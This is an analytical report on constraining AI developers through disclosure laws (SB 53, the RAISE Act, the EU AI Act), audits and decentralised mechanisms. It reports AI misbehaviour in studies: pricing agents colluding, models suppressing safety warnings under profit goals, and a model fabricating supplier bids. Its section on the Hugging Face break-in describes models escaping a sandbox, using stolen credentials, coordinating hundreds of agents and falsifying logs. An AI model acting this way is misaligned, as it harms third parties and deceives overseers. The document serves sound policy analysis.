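# How law and decentralised institutions can constrain the values and conduct of AI developers

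## Why AI developers' own aims are a problem for society

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Most research on it concerns training methods, but whose goals the system should pursue is a separate question. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier developers decide what to build, when to release it and how it should behave, and some of them set out the intended behaviour in a document called a model specification, or constitution. These companies' owners, leaders and customers have interests that may not match everyone else's. Lawmakers, courts, company founders and volunteers have proposed or tried many ways of holding developers to wider interests, from disclosure laws to votes on a blockchain.

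### Aligned with whom

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the alignment problem into direct and social alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or company that creates and runs it, regardless of the effect on others. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists largely of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them.

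Korinek and Balwit use the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model for a social network and gives it the goal of maximising user engagement. The model succeeds, and political polarisation rises steeply. Mark finds out and changes nothing. The model does what he wants but harms society at large, including people who never use the network. In a second version of the example, the polarisation dismays Mark. Direct alignment has failed in that version, because he gave the model a narrower goal than the one he really had, and better engineering could help him. When Mark doesn't care about the harm, better engineering can't solve the problem, and somebody else has to have power over him.

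A socially aligned AI system can still do some harm. One that displaces some jobs may be worth having, and society lets companies take each other's customers. Social alignment can also be defined without a complete account of what society wants, and no such account exists. Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under fairly mild conditions, every method of combining individual rankings except dictatorship can run into this sort of trouble. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ordering, which covers only the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. A system is socially misaligned if it contradicts those choices, and its operator is free to decide the rest.

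### The public as principal

Economists would call the relationship between Mark and his fellow citizens a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, gives a task to an agent, such as its managers, who has other aims and whom the principal cannot fully watch. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists three difficulties the principal may face. She may not know what the agent is like before she hires it (hidden information), she may not see what it does afterwards (hidden action), and she may be unable to prove what she does see to a court or regulator (non-verifiability). A principal who saw everything could in theory write a contract that rewarded good behaviour, so differing aims alone do not create the problem. Even an agent who shares the principal's aims can disappoint her if the principal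 knows too little.

LaCroix applies the principal-agent framework to people and the AI systems they use. The framework works about as well with the public as principal and the developer as agent, except that the public never hired the developer. No contract binds OpenAI to a person who has never used ChatGPT, and the nearest substitute is the law.

The public lacks information about the harm AI systems cause. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep developers from studying or publicising results that would hurt sales or invite regulation. It adds that companies' occasional disclosures about risk focus on malicious users and omit harm from ordinary commercial use. Korinek and Balwit describe a less sinister case, in which the operator does not know about the harm either and has little reason to look for it.

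### Where the aims diverge

Profit is the most obvious reason for developers' aims to diverge from society's, and this can happen without bad intent. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI agents set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent was told to maximise its firm's long-term profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices and were not told that their rival was a machine. By following their instructions, they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, at customers' expense. Under one wording of the instructions, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. The researchers then restarted some runs from an earlier point and inserted a passage of reasoning about avoiding price wars. Prices rose substantially, which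 suggests that concern about price wars was part of the cause. A 2026 revision of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than the original ones.

A profit goal can also stop warnings from reaching the people in charge. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight AI models from 2025 by having them review ambiguous safety documents for a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace incidents doubled each quarter but stayed below the reporting threshold. When an extra paragraph named profitability as the model's primary objective, the models recommended alerting the board in 60.5% of runs, down from 74.4% without it. More than 99% of their reasoning traces acknowledged the danger, but with the profit objective the models more often found a financial argument for not reporting it. An objective that mentioned only safety had no comparable effect.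 Models from OpenAI and xAI became more than 15 percentage points more likely to leave a risk unreported, while those from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly changed. Training can apparently prevent the effect, so whether a model is prone to it depends on the developer.

Competition discourages AI developers from restraint. Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the company would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also concluded that its core plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, without which it expects to lose to competitors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, the political scientist Sarah Kreps asked whether American developers will rethink their models'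 guardrails as freely downloadable Chinese models with fewer restrictions gain ground. Governments face similar pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that states compete over AI for economic and strategic gain while companies resist some regulation for the sake of future profits, and that none of this requires a deliberate scheme.

AI development also poses risks to people who are neither the developers' owners nor their customers. Anthropic's prospectus spends 69,800 words, about 30% of its length, on risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it treats catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic. This is a little unfair to the company, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. But nobody has to write an equivalent for everyone else, so Chakravorti proposes a "Public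 Risk Statement". The harms may be large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic itself warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Liability law is the traditional way to make whoever caused such harms pay for them.

AI developers' own moral and political views would matter even if money did not. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Many people would support Anthropic's refusal, but it rested on the convictions of its leaders, and other leaders could have decided differently. Those leaders are also hard to replace, because an entity that the co-founders control will hold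 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Korinek and Balwit argue that a perfect altruist running an AI system would solve social alignment in theory, but would become a dictator once their idea of what society wants differed from what it does want.

### Corporations as an earlier failure of alignment

Some critics think the problem long predates AI. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, O'Reilly (2023) borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". O'Reilly argues that society gave corporations one overriding objective, to raise profits and shareholder value, and that they pursue it at the expense of whatever that objective leaves out. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain them, but companies pay those people in stock options, which gives them the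 same reward function as the company. Purdue Pharma, O'Reilly's example, marketed OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed it. The company faced consequences only long after most of the damage was done. On this argument, AI systems will inherit the objectives of the corporations that own them, and a technical fix for direct alignment would only make the systems serve those objectives better. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws the radical conclusion that AI research should be separated from profit altogether, through non-profit or collective ownership, nationalisation, or an international laboratory modelled on CERN.

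The analogy is strong on incentives but weaker elsewhere, because corporations consist of people who can refuse, resign or talk to the press, and because lawmakers can rewrite part of the objective. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. How much this requirement changes is uncertain, because public benefit is much harder to measure than profit and the company has wide leeway in choosing how to measure it. A change of ownership would not remove the problem of leaders who want to do good as they see it, since the leaders of a state laboratory have opinions too.

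### Whether customers already discipline developers

Many people think this concern is exaggerated. They argue that companies generally give customers what they want, and lose business to competitors if they don't. A chatbot that insults people or invents legal advice costs its owner money. If so, buyers and existing regulation will shape the character of AI models far more than the private values of a few executives, and those values deserve less attention than they get.

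Economic theory partly supports this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that rent it, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. More safety training data lowers the firms' costs by reducing accidents, with diminishing returns. A firm that cuts its costs also takes sales from rivals, so competition generally drives the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But the provider, which corresponds to a frontier developer, may spend too little, because it earns only an access fee negotiated with each firm and recovers only part of what its safety work is worth to others. Minimum safety rules raise safety investment in this analysis, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors,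 not catastrophes.

Competition for customers can also reward deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated vending-machine business in which the model earned a record average balance of $11,182 while it fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Simulated customers may be easier to cheat than real ones, who complain in public and go elsewhere. Still, the market seems most reliable at correcting errors that paying customers notice and can trace to the product. It does much less about deception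 that sells or harm to people who were never customers, and a catastrophe would do its damage before customers could leave.

### Conduct and values

Outside constraints can act on a company's conduct or its values. Conduct is what the company does, such as which tests it runs, what it publishes and when it releases a model. Values are what its leaders want and what they write into the model specification.

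Courts and regulators can assess conduct more easily than motives. An inspector can establish whether a company filed a report or ran a test. Motives are close to a pure case of LaCroix's non-verifiability, because the same early release could come from greed or from a sincere belief that a careful company should stay ahead. A judge can find out whether a board discussed the public benefit, but would struggle to establish how much the directors cared about it.

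Courts infer intent when they must, usually from messages and testimony, but AI makes this harder. American price-fixing law requires an agreement between competitors, and the pricing agents that Fish and her colleagues tested never made one. Daniel Glad, a criminal antitrust enforcer at the US Justice Department, has said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company has to understand how its pricing technology works. This is a requirement about conduct, which a company can meet or fail whatever its executives intended.

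A model specification expresses values, but it is a text, so legislators can require developers to publish it or try to dictate its contents, and a few projects have let members of the public help write one. Outsiders can also test the model's behaviour. Korinek and Balwit observe that bias in lending is easier to establish when an algorithm makes the decisions than it was when individual loan officers did, and they favour norms that apply directly to AI systems as well as to the companies behind them. Such norms would leave a profit-driven company less room for misconduct, without anyone having to determine its executives' motives. However, a specification records what the developer intends, and the trained model may behave differently.

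### What "decentralised" can mean

Advocates of decentralised control over AI use the word for at least three arrangements, which can work against one another.

Decentralisation can mean that many people decide, whether by voting, deliberating on a panel or applying pressure. Korinek and Balwit call social norms decentralised in this sense, since employees, consumers and shareholders enforce them without any official in charge. But larger groups agree on less, so a large and varied public may firmly settle a few serious questions and leave most of a model specification open.

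Decentralisation can mean that several bodies hold vetoes, so that none gets its way alone. Anthropic's dispute with the government roughly followed this pattern. The company refused, the executive branch retaliated by designating it a supply-chain risk, a district court ruled largely for the company in August 2026, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Vetoes guard against one actor's bad judgement, but they also cause delay and block good decisions along with bad ones.

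Decentralisation can also mean that many developers compete, perhaps by building on open weights, which are model parameters that anyone may download and modify. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that publishing the weights of powerful models helps independent safety researchers and avoids concentrating power in a few hands, but makes it harder to ensure that whoever runs the models keeps them aligned. More competitors can also speed up the race, so dividing power among developers may weaken any restraint that voters or veto-holders have imposed.

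### Four questions for any mechanism

The word "decentralised" thus settles little about whether a mechanism will work, and the same goes for "law". Four questions are more useful:

- Who decides?
- What can they observe?
- What sanction follows if the developer misbehaves?
- How can the developer evade the mechanism, or get it undone?

Customer pressure shows how decentralised constraints work, and it needs no new institution. Each buyer decides separately, seeing the answers they receive but very little of what the model does to other people or how the company tested it. Developers lose revenue when buyers leave, but buyers are likely to leave only if a comparable product is available. A developer can therefore avoid the pressure by pleasing its customers at someone else's expense. The pressure can also disappear without any rule being repealed, if one developer's model becomes sufficiently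 better than the alternatives.

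## Laws that make developers publish safety plans and report incidents

Customers can't see how a company tested its model or what went wrong during development. Disclosure laws are meant to give the public, or at least the government, some of this information. They require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, describe each new model and report certain accidents to the authorities. California enacted the first American law of this kind in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties and some stricter ones.

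### How a promise becomes a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computer operations (additions and multiplications). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have heavier duties, and only they can be fined.

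SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased lending decisions, addictive chatbots or lost jobs, however many people they affect.

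A company must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. This summary is due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule.

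The company must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Several companies had published such frameworks voluntarily before 2025, but a company that ignored its own risked little more than embarrassment. For example, a framework might say that the company won't release a model able to help novices make a pathogen until its safeguards have passed a particular test. If the company skips the test and releases the model, the Attorney General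 can now sue without having to prove that anyone was hurt.

But if the company promises only to "consider" safeguards, the same release doesn't violate its framework. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards. It only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. This approach is defensible, since companies know far more about their models than legislators do, and detailed rules written in 2025 might already be obsolete. However, it rewards vagueness, because a company with a more specific framework has more ways to violate it.

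A company can also change its promise. It must publish the new version of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change, but SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. The law would therefore make a weakened promise public without preventing the change. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

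### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the legislature's version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban disappeared, and the fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation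 and does not separate first violations from later ones.)

New York is still stricter in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one occurred. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay fees to support the regulator. More importantly, the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, including further reporting requirements, without new legislation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53.

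The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, give instructions to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, as the compliance guide RiskTemplate (2026) explains. Providers have longer to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

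The EU's law requires companies to mitigate risks, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can object that a company's precautions are too weak. California's Attorney General, by contrast, has to show that the company broke its own framework, left out something the statute requires, or misled people.

A Code of Practice explains how to meet the EU duties. Companies may sign it or show compliance another way. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as in California, but send both to the AI Office. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights,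 property or the environment.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Computing power | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations for systemic risk |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
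| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

### Whether the computing threshold still catches frontier models

Lawmakers chose computing power because a company can calculate it before training starts and so know whether the law will apply. It was also a fair proxy for capability when the most capable models were reliably the ones with the largest training runs, but that has become less true. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much of the progress to better algorithms.

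Whether SB 53 covers those models depends on which stages of training Anthropic's figure includes. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in later stages, including reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Anthropic's figure covered only pretraining, the models could still exceed the threshold. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages. Most of the Claude models of 2026 therefore seem not to be "frontier models" under California law. New York uses the same threshold.

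When a developer builds a new model by modifying an earlier one, SB 53 counts the computing power used for the earlier model toward the new model's total. A series of upgrades could therefore cross the threshold together even if no single upgrade came close. If Anthropic counted each release separately, the figure may understate how close some of its models are to the threshold.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since one model above the 10^26 threshold is enough, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed it. But SB 53 requires companies to publish model reports and report incidents only for frontier models. For smaller models, it merely encourages them to report. Anthropic could therefore have to report an accident caused by one Claude model but not an identical accident caused by another, and a company that kept all its models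 slightly under 10^26 would have no duties under the statute.

The EU's rules cover more models. Their threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt in California and New York but classed as having systemic risk in the EU. The EU also counts all the computing power used to improve the model before release, including what was used to generate synthetic training data. This matters because a developer can give a small model some of a large one's ability by training it on the large one's output, and that training alone takes a fraction of the computing power. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

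Outsiders have trouble checking any of these numbers. The same LessWrong commenter had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now believes that several used less than a third of that. A regulator without access to the company's records would have to make similar guesses.

Direct measures of capability would avoid some of these problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's evidence that one simple measure, a model's accuracy at predicting text after pretraining, would work poorly by itself. Three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability, because reinforcement learning had improved them. Kaplan proposes combining tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how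 much AI contributes to building its successors.

Such tests give results only after training, too late for a company to learn that it needed a safety framework. California's Department of Technology will face this trade-off in its first review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify. Lowering the computing threshold to the EU's level would be a simple improvement, and the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heavier duties.

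### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released. KQED reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

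The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and got into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own experiment. An investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

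This is close to the kind of accident supporters of SB 53 had warned about. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The statute's definition makes this understandable. It recognises four types of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury.
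2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth requires no physical harm, and agents that falsify logs are plainly deceiving someone. But the deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

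SB 53 exempts tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exemption when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state has a stronger case on the other condition, that a catastrophe had become more likely, because a raid on one company for test answers is much less serious than 50 deaths. But many people would see hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody ordered as evidence of that increased risk. The statute gives no method for deciding, and the developer makes the first judgement because it has the logs and the state doesn't.

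A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That is reasonable, because the office would learn little from reports of every minor security problem. However, a definition that depends mostly on casualties and billion-dollar losses will exclude near misses, which a regulator most wants to study. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI's own leaders have since called for a stronger law, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

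The public knows the details because OpenAI published some of them and let in outside investigators, who agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their own models, and SB 53 didn't cover those either. European officials were somewhat better informed. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report by Foo from 31 July, quotes a Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the news became public. The Commission couldn't compel anything until two days after the report. The prospect of its new powers may have encouraged the companies to come forward, though both had other reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission.

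### What the fines amount to

A fine deters a violation only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.003% of revenue, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.01%. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $900 million.

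Suppose such a company had to delay a new model for a week to obey its safety framework, and the delay cost it 1% of that week's revenue, or nearly $6 million. Breaking the framework and paying California's maximum fine would be cheaper, even if the company were certain to be caught. Fines under SB 53 would match the largest European fine only if the company committed 900 violations and paid the maximum for each.

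The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. A lawsuit could expose internal messages and alarm customers, employees and investors, which might hurt a company far more than the fine, especially if it is about to go public. The European figure is also a maximum, and the AI Office may never impose a fine close to it. Still, SB 53 relies almost entirely on a company's concern for its reputation, so it is weakest against a developer that doesn't much care what people think.

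Besides fines, the EU's AI Office can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. For a large developer, losing the EU's customers for a year could cost more than the fine.

### The first months of European enforcement

In the year before 2 August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies, and it still prefers to try these first. Since that date it has also been able to demand documents, and refusing to answer is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the documents aren't enough, the office can test a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

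The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the office, and describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their extra duties. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

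In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are better than any SB 53 entitles California's emergency office to ask, because they don't depend on a death or a billion dollars of damage.

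The same newsletter describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That capacity is limited. Agence Europe reports that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and they oversee companies that each employ thousands of people.

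### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

The best-known precedent for these laws is partly encouraging. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress required factories to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released each year. The resulting Toxics Release Inventory did not limit emissions. The researcher James Hamilton later calculated that on the day the first figures came out in 1989, the listed companies lost an average of about $4 million each in stock market value. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by more than 40% over about a decade.

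Some of that decline came from other regulations, and some of it may not have been real. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, and found that the monitors did not always show the reported reductions. The reports for lead and nitric acid looked particularly doubtful. Companies had an incentive to look cleaner, and nobody systematically checked their figures.

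A newspaper could use the inventory to rank the worst polluters in its state, because a pound of benzene is the same at every factory. The safety frameworks that AI disclosure laws require are harder to compare. Each company chooses its own tests and danger levels, so a reader can't easily tell whether one company's "high" risk is worse than another's. California's incident reports are also exempt from its public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so an investor who wanted to sell shares in the company with the most accidents wouldn't learn which one it was. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw secret, but much weaker ones for hiding the company's name after it has fixed the flaw.

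Defenders of disclosure laws also argue that these laws can inform later regulation even if companies don't improve at once. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and acting too late if they wait. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, call this an evidence dilemma and see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence needed for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) starts from a more market-friendly position but similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

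This is the strongest argument for SB 53, and it applies even if the fines never deter anyone. But it depends on the government learning about the informative incidents. Legislators learned more about loss of control from the break-in at Hugging Face than from model reports, and they heard about it because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs enough information about serious incidents and must improve its ability to assess what companies tell it. A regulator that relies on evidence from the companies it oversees has the same problem as the officials who compiled the toxics inventory, and it needs independent measurements like those from air monitors.

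## Outside auditors and licensed private regulators

A company may promise in its safety framework to test every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen. Readers of the framework can't tell whether anyone ran the test, or whether the company released the model despite a bad result. An auditor can inspect the logs, interview the staff who ran the test and repeat part of it. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and government checks their claims, an approach Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify". According to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

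Whether an audit is worth anything depends mostly on five choices:

- Who picks and pays the auditor?
- What can the auditor see?
- What standard does the auditor apply?
- Who reads the report?
- Can the findings stop anything?

An auditor the company can replace has a reason to be lenient, and one who sees only the documents the company selects can do little more than confirm that they are consistent. The standard auditors apply also matters, because a company can follow a weak safety framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

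### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, otherwise resembles the laws in California and New York and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. The law firm Cooley explains that the auditor also assesses internal controls, identifies material deviations from the law and recommends improvements where appropriate. Auditors must have suitable expertise and avoid specified conflicts of interest.

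The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must also publish a summary and a redacted version. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. (The law firms disagree about the rest of the act. Cooley gives 2028 as its starting date, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) has some duties starting in January 2027.)

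SB 315 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a competent auditor should notice if a company skipped a pathogen test that its framework requires. But an audit doesn't help if the framework is too vague to require the test.

The auditor can't fine the company or delay a release. Enforcement is left to the Attorney General, who can seek the same fines as in New York. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice. Much of an audit's value to the public is that it makes the state more likely to discover a violation. But even if the auditor were certain to report a violation, the fine could cost the company less than delaying a release.

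### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit may also arrive months after a dangerous release. California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, and it is not yet law.

The bill would also require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, according to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary from Bauer-Kahan's office. Assessment before internal use matters because the break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal test. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information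 about it.

AB 1 would cover more models and companies than SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that it lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, which would probably bring in many of the Claude models that SB 53 seems to miss. Its strongest duties depend on spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so they could apply to a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, provided that legislators fix some technical problems. He also supports a more aggressive companion bill, SB 27, which would limit the pace of development.

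If the state assigns evaluators, a developer can't choose a lenient one, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Working on site should also help, because evaluators can hear about a failed test that nobody has written up and ask about it before the release.

Other American regulators have embedded staff in the companies they oversee, with mixed results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that federal regulators had around 110 staff embedded in the bank at the time, but none in that office. Embedded evaluators at an AI company could likewise miss dangerous work in a research team if they watched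 only the release process.

### The White House accord

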